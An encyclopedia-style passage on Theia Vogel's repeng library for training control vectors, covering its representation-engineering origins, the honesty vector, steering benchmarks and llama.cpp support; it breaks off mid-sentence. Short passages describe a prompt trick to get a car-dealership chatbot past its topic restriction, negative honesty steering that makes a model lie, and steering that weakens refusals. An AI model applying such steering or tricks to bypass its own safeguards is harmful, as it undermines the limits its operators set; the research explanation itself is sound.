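# repeng: Theia Vogel's library for training control vectors

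## What repeng is and what it took from representation engineering

repeng is a free Python library for changing how a language model behaves as it writes, without rewording the prompt and without retraining the model. Theia Vogel, an AI researcher and programmer (they/them or she/her), released it in January 2024. The user gives the library pairs of opposed prompts, for example an instruction to act extremely happy and an instruction to act extremely sad. From the model's internal activity on those prompts the library computes a direction that separates happy from sad. The user can then add that direction back while the model generates text, weakly or strongly, or subtract it. Vogel introduced the library in a blog post, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, with examples from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model made by the company Mistral AI.

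The method behind repeng is about three months older than the library. It comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which presents representation engineering (RepE) as a way to make AI systems more transparent and easier to control. Vogel took one part of that paper, made it very easy to use, and left out most of the rest.

### Hidden states and control vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

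A control vector is a set of directions, one per layer, each of them a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. (Many researchers say "steering vector" for the same thing.) To apply it, the software adds the direction to the hidden state on its way into the layer:

$$h_{l+1} = f_l(h_l + s \cdot v_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state entering layer $l$, $f_l$ is the layer's computation, $v_l$ is the control vector's direction for that layer, and $s$ is the strength. At $s = 0$ the model runs as usual, and a negative $s$ pushes it towards the opposite trait. repeng adds the vector at every token, including those the model has just written.

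Vogel illustrates this with the question "What does being an AI feel like?" The unmodified Mistral-7B replied that it has no feelings and that its purpose is to assist users. With a happiness vector added, it described being an AI as "absolutely fantastic". With the vector subtracted, it first replied that it doesn't have feelings as humans do, then wrote of "feeling worthless and unappreciated". The prompt and the model's learned weights were the same in all three runs.

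Prompting also changes the hidden states, but only indirectly. An instruction adds tokens, and how much it affects the answer depends on the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. It is also hard to strengthen or weaken an instruction by a known amount. Vogel says that with a control vector, the paired prompts set the direction, and the strength is a separate number that users can adjust without changing the wording.

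Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples. That takes more computing power than making a control vector, and it leaves the user with a modified model to store and run. A control vector leaves the weights as they are, and setting its strength to zero undoes it. Vogel made one for Mistral-7B in just over a minute. But the user needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out models offered only through a chat window or an ordinary API.

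### What Zou and colleagues did

Much research on the insides of neural networks works from the bottom up, tracing how individual neurons connect into circuits. Zou and colleagues argued for working from the top down, studying patterns across the whole hidden state. They were mainly interested in safety, so the traits they looked for included honesty, morality and power-seeking.

The researchers' procedure for finding a trait has three steps. For honesty, an example Vogel later reused, they took true statements from a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell. They presented each statement twice as the model's own words, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. Two prompts that differ only in the trait of interest form a contrast pair.

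Next they cut the statement off after each token and recorded the hidden state of the last remaining token. They reasoned that the model has to use the instruction again for every new token it produces, so each cut gives a usable sample. Both prompts in a pair end in the same words, so subtracting one hidden state from the other should cancel most of what concerns the statement and leave mostly what concerns honesty.

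The last step turns many such differences into a single direction per layer. The researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of data points varies most after subtracting their average. The points they fed into it were

$$d_i = (-1)^i \,(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-})$$

where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the hidden states from the honest and the dishonest prompt of pair $i$. The factor $(-1)^i$ flips every other difference. It looks like a technicality, but it has a real effect: half the differences now point from dishonest to honest and half point the other way, so their average is close to zero and the trait itself becomes the main thing that varies. PCA cannot tell which end of the resulting line is the honest one, so the researchers settled the sign with labelled examples. They called the result a reading vector.

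The reading vector is named for its first use, which was to measure how strongly a trait is present. The dot product of a hidden state and the reading vector gives a score for the trait at that token. On held-out examples, this score distinguished honest from dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy. Zou and colleagues then built a simple lie detector by summing the scores over the middle 20 layers. It responded to deliberate falsehoods and to made-up facts that did not look like intentional lies. But it also responded when the model was only writing about the consequences of lying, and a similar indicator for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. So the scores track something associated with the trait, but it's unclear how far they track intent.

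The second use is control, which means adding the vector to the hidden states or subtracting it. Alex Turner and colleagues had already described steering GPT-2-XL, an older and much smaller model, by adding a vector to its activations in May 2023. Their later paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), presents the technique as Activation Addition (ActAdd). ActAdd needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", rather than a dataset, and it uses the difference between their activations directly, without PCA.

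Zou and colleagues compared a variant of ActAdd with three of their own methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat. The figures are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Method | What it does | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Runs the model as it is | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| ActAdd (variant) | Adds the difference between two opposed prompts | 33.7 | 38.8 |
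| Reading vector | Adds one fixed direction per layer, whatever the input | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | Runs each new input under both opposed prompts and adds the difference | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | Trains small extra weight matrices to imitate the effect of the contrast vector | 42.3 | 47.5 |

Telling the models to be more truthful did not raise the score. The contrast vector did best by a wide margin, but it required more than three times the usual computation for every answer. LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation) avoids the extra computation but is a form of fine-tuning.

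### What repeng kept and what it left out

repeng implements the reading vector, used for control. By the paper's own numbers this is the weakest of the three methods that Zou and colleagues proposed, with a gain of 3.1 points on the smaller model and 6.5 on the larger one. It is also the cheapest and simplest. The user computes the direction once and can then save it, share it, and apply it to any prompt for the price of one addition per layer. For a hobbyist's tool I think most people would make the same choice, but the paper's best results on honesty say little about what repeng can do, because they came from other methods.

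Vogel's only stated reason for choosing PCA from the paper's options is that it "seemed to work well". Zou and colleagues had compared several ways of extracting a direction for a different concept, how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is. PCA did well, but the difference of means (the average hidden state on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones) did best.

Vogel's honesty prompts even reuse the paper's sentence about pretending to be a person "making statements about the world", but with "untruthful" where the paper's appendix has "dishonest". The roughly 300 facts that complete the prompts also come from the paper's authors, as does the technique of cutting the facts off at different points. On the *repeng* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, Vogel credits the paper's repository for some of the code and asks academic users to cite the paper.

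Vogel's recipe omits one step from representation engineering, alternating the sign of the differences, so every difference runs from negative to positive. In *Two bugs in repeng*, a user who publishes as bamdad explains that this matters because PCA first subtracts the average difference. That average is the difference between the positive and negative means, which one would expect to carry the trait, so only the variation from pair to pair remains. With ordinary contrast pairs, that variation can still point along the trait, since some pairs bring it out more strongly than others. bamdad's complaint concerns only datasets in which the positive prompt never changes.

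The largest part of representation engineering that repeng leaves out is reading traits from a model. Zou and colleagues' package, *Representation Engineering (RepE)*, has one pipeline for reading traits and another for controlling them, plus a framework for evaluating models through the reading scores. The basic repeng script needs a model wrapper, the control vector, and an entry for a prompt pair. Vogel mentions the possibility of tracking an honesty score to catch a model lying, but adds in a footnote, "I didn't try that, yet." Vogel's recipe also omits contrast vectors, LoRRA, and two alternatives to plain addition that the paper describes. One amplifies whatever amount of the trait is already present, and the other removes the trait's direction from the hidden state.

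This narrows the evidence that a repeng experiment produces. Zou and colleagues list four tests for whether a direction represents a concept: whether it correlates with the concept, whether adding it changes the model's behaviour, whether removing it damages performance, and whether putting it back repairs the damage. Vogel's demonstrations use only the second test. They can show that a direction changes what the model writes, but not that the model relies on that direction when it produces honest or happy text without steering.

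### Releases and upkeep

Vogel published version 0.1.0 on 21 January 2024 and version 0.2.0 on 4 March, according to piwheels' *repeng* page. The changelog, reproduced on Safety CLI's *Repeng* page, says that 0.2.0 let users combine control vectors through arithmetic and export them to GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp. Vogel added support for GPT-2 a day later. Version 0.3.1, in July, added import from GGUF, an experimental training method, umap, and another method, pca_center. The changelog describes pca_center as more accurate, but the original method, pca_diff, remained the default.

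Version 0.4.0 (14 December 2024) added support for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few items from a very long list of learned features, many of which a person can recognise and name. Computing a control vector from these features instead of the raw hidden states might mix fewer unrelated concepts into it. Vogel had suggested something like this in the original post, hoping it would stop the text from degenerating when a vector was applied at high strength.

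That was still the newest release in November 2026, almost two years later. Vogel's homepage describes them as repeng's maintainer, but they don't seem to spend much time on it. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back small projects, they called their open-source work a side project. They proposed closing repeng's open issues only as a fallback use for a grant of $20,000 or more, if a planned steering plugin for vLLM, a program for running models at high speed, proved infeasible. EasySteer, another project that brings steering to vLLM, already uses some of repeng's code.

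The README on PyPI warns that training does not work on mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Vogel thinks this is fixable in theory. The restriction matters more now than it did in early 2024 because many of the largest open models have since adopted that design.

bamdad found a further problem, in reproducibility. For hidden states as wide as those of current language models, the library's PCA step uses a randomised algorithm without fixing its random seed, so the same prompts give a slightly different vector each time. For strong concepts the difference is too small to notice. For weak or abstract ones the cosine similarity between runs (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) fell to between 0.52 and 0.90, which is bad news for anyone trying to repeat an experiment exactly. The remedy is a one-line change,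 and bamdad submitted it to the repository.

### Reception

Vogel's post reached far more people than a software announcement usually does. They reported 65,000 clicks in the Manifund proposal. On 18 February 2024 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison linked to it in *Representation Engineering* (Willison, 2024), praising its "delightfully clear explanation" and remarking on how easy the vectors are to create and apply. Around the same time the podcast Practical AI spent much of an episode, *Representation Engineering (Activation Hacking)*, walking through the post. Co-host Daniel Whitenack advised listeners to try ordinary prompting first, and suggested control vectors as a possible next step before the expense of fine-tuning.

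This is good evidence that the post explained the technique well and found an audience, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Willison called the worked examples "very convincing", but most show one answer from the model at each setting, to a prompt Vogel picked.

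## The honesty vector for Mistral-7B

The post's main worked example is an honesty vector. Vogel includes the complete script, so readers can see what repeng computes at each step and how the model's answers change with the vector's strength.

### From 300 facts to one direction per layer

The script turns each of the roughly 300 borrowed facts into many contrast pairs. The first prompt in each pair gives the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" and starts the model's reply with the opening of the fact. The second prompt is identical except that it says "untruthful" instead of "honest". The first pair uses only the first token of the fact, the next uses the first two, and so on, stopping a few tokens before the end so that the model always has something left to complete. A fact of 20 tokens gives 14 pairs.

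repeng then runs the model over all these prompts and keeps the hidden state of the last token at each layer. For pair $i$ and layer $l$, it subtracts the negative from the positive:

$$d_{i,l} = h_{i,l}^{+} - h_{i,l}^{-}$$

PCA then reduces these differences to one direction per layer:

$$v_l = \underset{\|w\|=1}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( w \cdot (d_{i,l} - \bar{d}_l) \big)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $\bar{d}_l$ is the average difference at layer $l$, and $w$ ranges over all directions of length 1.

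The sum is the same for $v_l$ and $-v_l$, so the sign must be chosen in a separate step. Zou and colleagues scored the same prompts along the new direction. If the honest prompts mostly score lower than the untruthful ones, the direction is backwards and must be multiplied by −1. repeng needs an equivalent step so that a positive strength means "more honest".

On Vogel's machine, collecting the hidden states took 48 seconds and the PCA took another 20. The PCA ran on 31 layers, but the script steers only 13 of them, the fifth through seventeenth from the end, which are layers 16 to 28 of Mistral-7B's 32. Vogel gives no reason for choosing these layers.

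### What the strength does

A PCA direction has length 1 regardless of the size of the differences it was computed from, so the strength alone sets the length of the added vector. At strength 2, repeng adds a vector of length 2 at each steered layer. Later layers also receive the earlier additions, so the total effect is larger than that of any single addition.

The effect of a strength of 2 depends on the length of the model's hidden states, which varies between models and layers. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) corrected for this in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* by multiplying each PCA vector by the length of the hidden states in their training data. Without such a correction, a strength that suits Mistral-7B may be much too weak or too strong for another model, so users have to find a good value by trial and error.

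Vogel tested the honesty vector on a question from the original paper. The user is late for work after a night of partying, doesn't want to lose their job, and asks what to tell their boss "instead".

| Strength | What Mistral-7B answered |
|---|---|
| −2 | The sky was green, "I went out on the moon", and a pencil is a secret weapon |
| −1.5 | The party was a work event, and finishing important projects took until late |
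| −0.3 | An apology for staying out "much later than planned at a social gathering" |
| 0 | An apology for staying up late "due to unforeseen circumstances" |
| 2 | "I would be honest and explain the situation", with an apology and a promise to do better |
| 3 | Repeated phrases about a global pandemic that caused a global pandemic |

The model's answers seem to become gradually less truthful as the vector's coefficient becomes more negative. Vogel calls the answer at −0.3 "slightly sanitized, but essentially true". At −1.5 the model produced a lie that a boss might believe, and at −2 it produced false nonsense that would not work as an excuse.

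The results on the positive side are less convincing. The answer at strength 2 discusses honesty and responsibility but never mentions a party or a late night. The answer at −0.3, where the vector pushes slightly towards untruthfulness, reveals more than the unsteered answer or the one at strength 2, and is the most honest of the six if honesty means telling the boss what happened. One question can't establish a pattern, but here adding the vector made the model write more about honesty without making it more forthcoming.

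At strength 3 the text broke down. After the pandemic sentences, the model repeated that it is important "to be honest and honest in the world we face", even though the script applies a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Vogel reports that the text consistently mentions the pandemic when this vector is applied at high strength, and suggests that the model may have learned to associate honesty with the pandemic, or that superposition may be the cause. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and a large change along one also changes others.

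Højer and colleagues applied vectors for reasoning tasks to the middle layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct and compared its output probabilities with and without steering. On a set of deduction problems, the KL divergence between them grew with the square of the steering strength. If the honesty vector behaves similarly, strength 3 disturbs the model's output more than twice as much as strength 2, which would help explain why the usable range is so narrow.

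### The result Vogel called a mystery

Near the end of the post, Vogel tested the same honesty vector on a question about somebody else by asking the model whether a person who asks "How can I avoid going to prison?" has honest intentions. The unsteered model replied that the person "may not have entirely honest intentions". With the vector added, it replied that the person honestly wanted to learn how to avoid prison. With the vector subtracted, it answered no, because the person had asked how to avoid prison, not how to behave lawfully.

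This is odd because every training prompt told the model itself to be honest or untruthful. Vogel asks whether such vectors change the model's intentions or only make words related to the topic more likely, and leaves the question open. Neither explanation fits this result well. A model that intends to deceive has no obvious reason to think worse of a stranger. Both steered answers contain the word "honest", so a simple boost to honesty words doesn't explain why only one is favourable.

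A more natural reading is that the direction represents the honesty of whoever the text is about. In the training prompts that person is always the speaker, so PCA cannot separate "I am being honest" from "this person is honest". Zou and colleagues' lie detector had a similar problem, since it also responded when the model was only writing about lying. But a general tendency to approve of things, or to answer yes, would produce the same three replies. Separating these explanations would take many more questions, including some where the honest answer is unfavourable.

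### The other demonstrations

Vogel made the other vectors the same way, changing the personas and sometimes the text that follows them. For the "trippy" vector, the personas were "high on psychedelic drugs" and "sober from psychedelic drugs". The second phrase is deliberately awkward because "sober" alone would have mixed alcohol into the direction. The example on PyPI prompts the model to pitch a TV show. At strength 1, the model described "a wild ride through a world of vibrant colors". At 2.2, it began a similar sentence, then produced broken characters and a long string of the letter o. At −2.2, it pitched a show about a serious young journalist who makes sure the facts are accurate.

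The lazy vector had a much smaller effect. When asked how to reverse a list in Python, the model gave one method with the vector added and two with it subtracted. Vogel thinks training on coding questions would work better than the general text they used.

A vector for creativity had a clearer effect on a story about an idol. The unsteered model made the idol a pop group, and the model with the vector subtracted made it some kind of pop star. With the vector added, the model wrote about white-robed worshippers of "the great and powerful X". Vogel, who doesn't generally like fiction by language models, considered this an improvement.

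The self-awareness vector shows how easily a direction can capture an unintended concept. With the vector added, the model described itself as a system for understanding "the complexities of human emotions and behavior". Vogel thinks self-awareness had become entangled with human emotion, presumably because people usually write about the two together. Rewording the prompts didn't fix it. Mentioning mindfulness made the model sound like a therapist, and mentioning enlightenment made it sound like a keen meditator. Users can only detect this kind of contamination by reading the model's output, because the training procedure has no check for it.

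The most practical demonstration is a chatbot for a car dealership. It had instructions to refuse questions unrelated to cars, and Vogel tried to get around them by asking for the seventh planet and insisting that this was "car related". The unsteered model named a planet (Saturn, which is wrong). With a vector for a dealership assistant who is only interested in cars, the model described the seventh car in the inventory. Vogel argues that such tricks work by adding tokens that distract the model from its instructions, whereas a control vector acts on every token and a user can't remove it with a prompt. The argument is plausible, but the steered model also failed to follow its instructions, since it made up a car when it should have refused.

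Vogel also notes that steering can work in the opposite direction and weaken a model's refusals.

Vogel didn't measure these effects or count how often they appear. The honesty script always chooses the most probable next token, so Vogel didn't pick each answer from several random attempts. But a slightly different question might have produced a much less striking answer.

### Control vectors against prompting

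Vogel shows that an ordinary prompt can closely reproduce the lie at strength −1.5. When told to pretend to be an untruthful person, the unsteered model invented a family emergency and said it had stayed up late on important work. Vogel doesn't claim that control vectors are better than prompts, but thinks the prompt lacks a separate strength setting that can make the lie slightly bigger or smaller.

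That claim is about fine adjustment. Researchers have since tested at scale whether a control vector gets a model to do what a user wants as well as a good prompt does.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and several steering methods on 500 concepts for each setting, with 144 training examples per concept. The researchers used two of Google's small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and steered one layer at a time. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which the researchers added before the user's request. A language model judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the request, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering method and kept the best one for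 each concept, so a badly chosen strength doesn't explain the results.

Prompting averaged 0.894, higher than every steering and fine-tuning method. Difference of means averaged 0.239 and PCA 0.105. Prompting improved from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while difference of means barely changed. Two model sizes are only weak evidence of a trend, but these results give no reason to expect steering to match prompting as models improve.

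The concepts in AxBench came from automatically generated labels for features of sparse autoencoders. Many of these concern particular words or tokens, unlike "honest" or "lazy". In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of detail. In one personality example, the model must express autonomy at the broad level, do so by presenting decisions as self-made at the middle level, and use the exact expression "self-authored" at the finest level. Each domain has eight concepts at each level, with 70 training questions and 30 test questions per concept. A judge model again scores concept, instruction-following and fluency, this time from 0 to 4.

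The AxBench column below averages both Gemma models. The SteerEval columns are for Gemma-2-9B, and all scores are harmonic means.

| Method | AxBench (0–2) | SteerEval, overall (0–4) | Personality, broad | Personality, manner | Personality, exact words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.81 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 1.11 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 1.98 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
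| Prompting, no examples | 0.894 | 3.10 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |

For broad personality traits, difference of means did as well as prompting. When the model had to use particular words, it did no better than leaving the model alone. So the poor results in AxBench are probably partly due to its choice of concepts, and the traits in Vogel's post are the kind that steering handles best. However, PCA did much worse than prompting even on broad traits.

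Neither PCA score directly measures repeng's performance. In AxBench, "PCA" means the main direction of variation among the positive examples alone. Wu and colleagues also tested a method closer to repeng's, which runs PCA on differences between examples, and it scored 0.127. But it pairs the examples at random, so many pairs contain two examples of the same kind, and differences in subject matter don't cancel out as they do in repeng, where both prompts in a pair end in the same words. SteerEval uses matched pairs, but each pair is two minimally different answers to the same question, rather than one text under two personas as in repeng. Xu and colleagues describe PCA as estimating a direction from "representation statistics", which doesn't specify whether they ran it on the differences between those answers or on the positive answers alone.

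The closest test of repeng's calculation is in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025). Im and Li ran PCA on differences between matched pairs, each made of the same multiple-choice question with opposite answers, and steered one layer of a 7B Llama chat model. Difference of means beat PCA on all seven behaviours they tested. On corrigibility (accepting correction from humans) it reached 90% accuracy against PCA's 68%, and on refusal 90% against 64%. The smallest gaps were six percentage points.

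This comparison doesn't control for the length of the vectors. Im and Li tried strengths from 0.5 to 3 for both methods. Their PCA vector has length 1, so the vector they added was never longer than 3, but the difference of means keeps its natural length and may have been much longer. Some of the gap could therefore come from strength rather than direction. Their plots for corrigibility are better evidence against PCA, since length doesn't affect them. In those plots, the positive and negative examples separate clearly along the difference of means but not along the PCA direction.

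One result does favour a PCA vector over a prompt, on the same version of Mistral-7B-Instruct that Vogel used. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025) tested *Dialz*, another Python steering library that, like repeng, defaults to PCA on differences between paired prompts. They used 150 requests designed to elicit stereotypes, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (least stereotypical) to 10. For race, the average fell from 7.1 to 5.0 when they added a sentence asking for a fair and unbiased answer, and to 2.2 with steering. The averages with the prompt and with steering were 4.8 and 3.2 for religion, and 4.5 and 4.3 for gender.

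The prompt in that test was one fixed sentence, a weaker baseline than the tailored prompts in AxBench. The ratings also don't measure whether the model did what the user asked. In the example that Siddique and colleagues print, the steered model explained why stereotypes are harmful instead of writing the requested story. That answer would score well here but poorly on instruction following in AxBench.

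These comparisons don't test Vogel's point about adjustment, because each uses a fixed strength or selects the best one. In a separate experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, Xu and colleagues varied the strength of a difference-of-means vector and a trained vector. Raising it generally made the concept more prominent, until the model began to follow instructions less well and write less fluently. The pattern was clearest for broad traits and less regular for detailed ones. This supports Vogel's idea that traits such as honesty or laziness can be adjusted by degree, although the experiment didn't include PCA vectors.

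## Control vectors in llama.cpp and hobbyists' creative writing

repeng loads a model into Python through Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face, usually with the weights at full precision. Mistral-7B then needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, at two bytes for each of its seven billion weights, and a model ten times larger needs ten times as much. Most hobbyists don't have that kind of hardware. They use llama.cpp to run quantised models, which are compressed copies that store each weight in fewer bits. At about four bits per weight, Mistral-7B shrinks to roughly 4 gigabytes.

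Quantisation rounds a model's weights but doesn't change the number of layers or the length of the hidden states. A control vector made with the full model therefore fits the quantised one, and it should still work as long as the rounding changes the hidden states only a little. In the README on PyPI, Vogel says users can export a vector as GGUF and apply it in llama.cpp to any quantised version of the model. For Mistral-7B, the file holds 31 directions of 4,096 numbers each, or about half a megabyte. So one person with a large machine can make a vector, and anyone who runs the same model can download it.

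### How llama.cpp applies a vector

Vogel also wrote llama.cpp's support for control vectors. They added it through pull request 5970 (a proposed code change) in March 2024, the same month repeng gained GGUF export. A $5,000 grant paid for the llama.cpp work.

At each layer, llama.cpp checks whether it has a direction for that layer and whether the layer lies within the range the user chose. If so, it adds the direction to the hidden state. With several vectors loaded, the calculation is

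$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \sum_k s_k \, v_{k,l} \qquad \text{for } a \le l \le b$$

Here $k$ is the number of vectors, $s_k$ is the strength of each, and $a$ and $b$ are the first and last steered layers. llama.cpp computes the sum once, when it loads the files, so using five vectors takes no more computation per token than using one.

Users apply control vectors from the command line. The option `--control-vector` takes a file and applies it at strength 1, and `--control-vector-scaled` takes a file and a strength. Users can repeat either option to add several vectors, according to Debian's manual page. A third option, `--control-vector-layer-range`, takes the first and last layers to apply the vectors to. The documentation for llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* includes an example with strength 0.8 on layers 10 to 31, and a tip that vectors work better above layer 10.

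Changing a vector's strength takes one line of code in repeng, but llama.cpp applies strengths while loading the model, so changing one means reloading it. This is a nuisance for users of llama-server, the version that stays in memory and answers requests from other programs. In *Feature Request* (2024), posted on 6 December, a user who writes fiction described building a web page with a slider for each vector, but having to restart the server and reload the model after every change. They asked for a way to set strengths while the server runs, as it already allowed for LoRA adapters (small add-on files produced by fine-tuning). The request was still open in May 2026, so users probably still have to restart.

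The early support also had gaps that were easy to miss. llama.cpp has a separate function for each type of model, and each function needs a line that adds the control vector. The functions for Qwen2 and Command-R, a model popular with the fiction writers discussed below, lacked that line, so loading a vector had no effect on those models. llama.cpp's *fixes #7999* moved the addition into one shared function and called it from every model type then supported. Later model types lacked the call until March 2026, when the developers of llama.cpp added it to Qwen3.5, Qwen-Next and all the others still missing it.

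Loading several vectors had a similar problem. If the files ended at different layers, llama.cpp loaded only the first and gave no warning, according to a notice on *Creative Writing Control Vectors*, a download page for control vectors. A fix followed on 27 June 2024. If someone reported before these fixes that a vector did nothing, the model may have been running without it, so the report is weak evidence about the vector.

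### Making vectors without Python

On 15 June 2024 llama.cpp's developers added a program that makes control vectors directly from GGUF models, according to the file history of *cvector-generator* (2024). It runs on compressed models and doesn't need a graphics card, so hobbyists could make and apply control vectors without repeng.

The program still shows repeng's influence. The commit message for llama.cpp's *Add cvector-generator example* describes a set of prompt templates built "like the control vector Python implementation", which is almost certainly repeng. The documentation includes a sample prompt for the model to act like an extremely happy person, similar to Vogel's own example. The commit message also describes an intermediate version whose vector "clearly has the right idea, but makes the model incoherent".

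The calculation differs from repeng's, though. Repeng uses only the last token, while cvector-generator compares the two prompts at every token, discards the positions where the difference is zero (as it is until the prompts diverge), and runs PCA on the rest. According to a hobbyist who publishes as jukofyork, the program computes the main eigenvector of $A^{\top}A$, where $A$ holds the differences. This formula doesn't subtract the average difference first, so if it is accurate, llama.cpp's PCA keeps the part of the signal that repeng's default removes.

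Ten days later the developers added a second method, `mean`, which averages the differences instead of using PCA. This is the difference of means, which did better than PCA in Im and Li's tests. PCA is the default here as well, so users have to select `mean` themselves.

### jukofyork's creative-writing vectors

jukofyork made the most elaborate set of hobbyist vectors, releasing several versions during 2024. They wanted language models to write dark fiction, but the models kept giving grim characters a change of heart in the first chapter. In *Control vector discussion*, a long thread from that year on Hugging Face's model-sharing site, jukofyork called redemption arcs their main enemy.

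Version 2.0 covered five traits, each with two opposite ends:

- storytelling (explicit or descriptive)
- character focus (narration or dialogue)
- setting (localised or expansive)
- society (lawful or chaotic)
- outlook (positive or negative)

For each trait, jukofyork wrote three classes of instructions instead of repeng's two. Two describe authors at opposite ends of the trait, and the third is a neutral baseline, with sentences such as "You are an author." Each class has ten instructions, and jukofyork ran each instruction with about 1,000 story prompts. That gives about 30,000 hidden states per trait at each layer of each model.

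jukofyork's reason for using so many was statistical. PCA and similar methods depend on a covariance matrix, which records how every number in the hidden state varies with every other. A reliable estimate needs at least one sample per number, and the models in question had between about 4,000 and 11,500 numbers per hidden state. The cost was considerable. The 30 vectors of version 1.0 required nearly a terabyte of saved hidden states.

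Another participant, ChuckMcSneed, used the difference of means with only five samples, by jukofyork's count. The samples were longer texts that a model had written and ChuckMcSneed had heavily edited. ChuckMcSneed was happy with the results too. Estimating an average takes far fewer samples than estimating a covariance matrix, so both could be right about their own method. jukofyork later acknowledged that their own sample count might be overkill, since they keep only the top few directions.

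### The clock-hands argument

ChuckMcSneed reported that a vector trained to remove clichés left the model Command R+ unable to write coherently in one genre. They blamed its training data, which they thought was so monotonous in that genre that the model had learned no other way to write it. jukofyork suspected the two-class method, having once made a vector that stopped a model from writing stories at all.

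They explained the problem with a clock face. The baseline is at the centre, and the two hands point to the hidden states for the two opposed instructions. A two-class method measures only the gap between the tips of the hands. At six o'clock the hands point in opposite directions, so moving along the gap leads away from one trait and towards the other. At twelve o'clock the hands point the same way but one is longer, so moving along the gap only makes the text more or less "storyish", in jukofyork's word. A vector that subtracts too much storyishness could plausibly do serious damage to a model's fiction.

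Cosine similarity between the two vectors would catch the bad cases if both were long, but one is often so short that noise can point it in any direction. jukofyork instead tested whether reversing one vector made the two classes easier to tell apart.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose that along some direction the two classes lie at +2 and +5 from the baseline. The gap is 3, and flipping one of them widens it to 7, so the direction is bad. If they lie at −2 and +3, the gap is 5 and flipping narrows it to 1, so the direction is good. For any positions $p$ and $q$,

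$$(p+q)^2 - (p-q)^2 = 4pq$$

so flipping narrows the gap exactly when $p$ and $q$ have opposite signs.

jukofyork first broke the gap into many directions and kept those that passed the test. The method they settled on, which jukofyork describes in *control-vectors*, uses the product $pq$ directly. It starts by subtracting the baseline from each class:

$$a_i = h_i^{-} - h_i^{0}, \qquad b_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{0}$$

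where $h_i^0$ is the baseline's hidden state for sample $i$. Leaving aside the subtraction of averages, PCA on two-class differences looks for a direction $w$ that makes the following large:

$$\sum_i \big(w \cdot (b_i - a_i)\big)^2 = \sum_i \Big[ (w \cdot a_i)^2 + (w \cdot b_i)^2 - 2\,(w \cdot a_i)(w \cdot b_i) \Big]$$

The first two terms can make the total large even if only one class moves along $w$. jukofyork keeps only the cross term. They stack the $a_i$ into a matrix $A$ and the $b_i$ into a matrix $B$ and compute the symmetrised cross-covariance matrix

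$$C' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A^{\top}B + B^{\top}A), \qquad w^{\top} C' w = \sum_i (w \cdot a_i)(w \cdot b_i)$$

The eigenvectors of $C'$ are the candidate directions. A direction's eigenvalue is large in magnitude only if both classes move along it, and negative if they move to opposite sides. Averaging $A^{\top}B$ with its transpose guarantees real eigenvectors.

jukofyork writes that the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the right one about 90% of the time. By the formula above, opposed classes give negative eigenvalues, so the written description probably leaves out a change of sign. In the remaining cases jukofyork combines several eigenvectors, choosing them by how well each separates the two classes relative to the spread within each class.

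The geometric argument is correct, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Anything the two instructions share cancels out if it is equally strong in both, so only an imbalance does harm. The argument also applies to the difference of means, which is the gap between the tips. Yet the difference of means did as well as prompting on SteerEval's broad personality traits, so the imbalance can't always matter much. It may be small for repeng's honesty prompts, which differ by a single word. jukofyork's instructions are long descriptions of different kinds of author, which leaves more room for an imbalance.

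jukofyork also tried ordinary PCA on the differences between matched pairs, the same basic approach as repeng's default. They found it "really bad in comparison", with nearly every sentence starting with "he" or something similar. This is a direct comparison, but an informal one. jukofyork didn't publish a count, and the test ran on their own code and prompts rather than on repeng.

### Setting the strength

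jukofyork's vectors also spare users much of the trial and error that repeng's length-1 directions require. jukofyork measures how far the instructions themselves move the hidden states along each direction, on average, and gives the direction that length. At strength 1.0 the vector then pushes about as hard as the instruction did. This also adjusts for depth, because hidden states grow from layer to layer. jukofyork leaves out the last layer, where the averages are often 10 to 100 times larger than elsewhere.

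Later versions come with a third file for each trait, called a "de-bias" vector. A model's normal style rarely sits halfway between, say, simple and ornate language. If the simple and ornate instructions move the hidden states by $m^{-}$ and $m^{+}$ from the baseline, the three files contain

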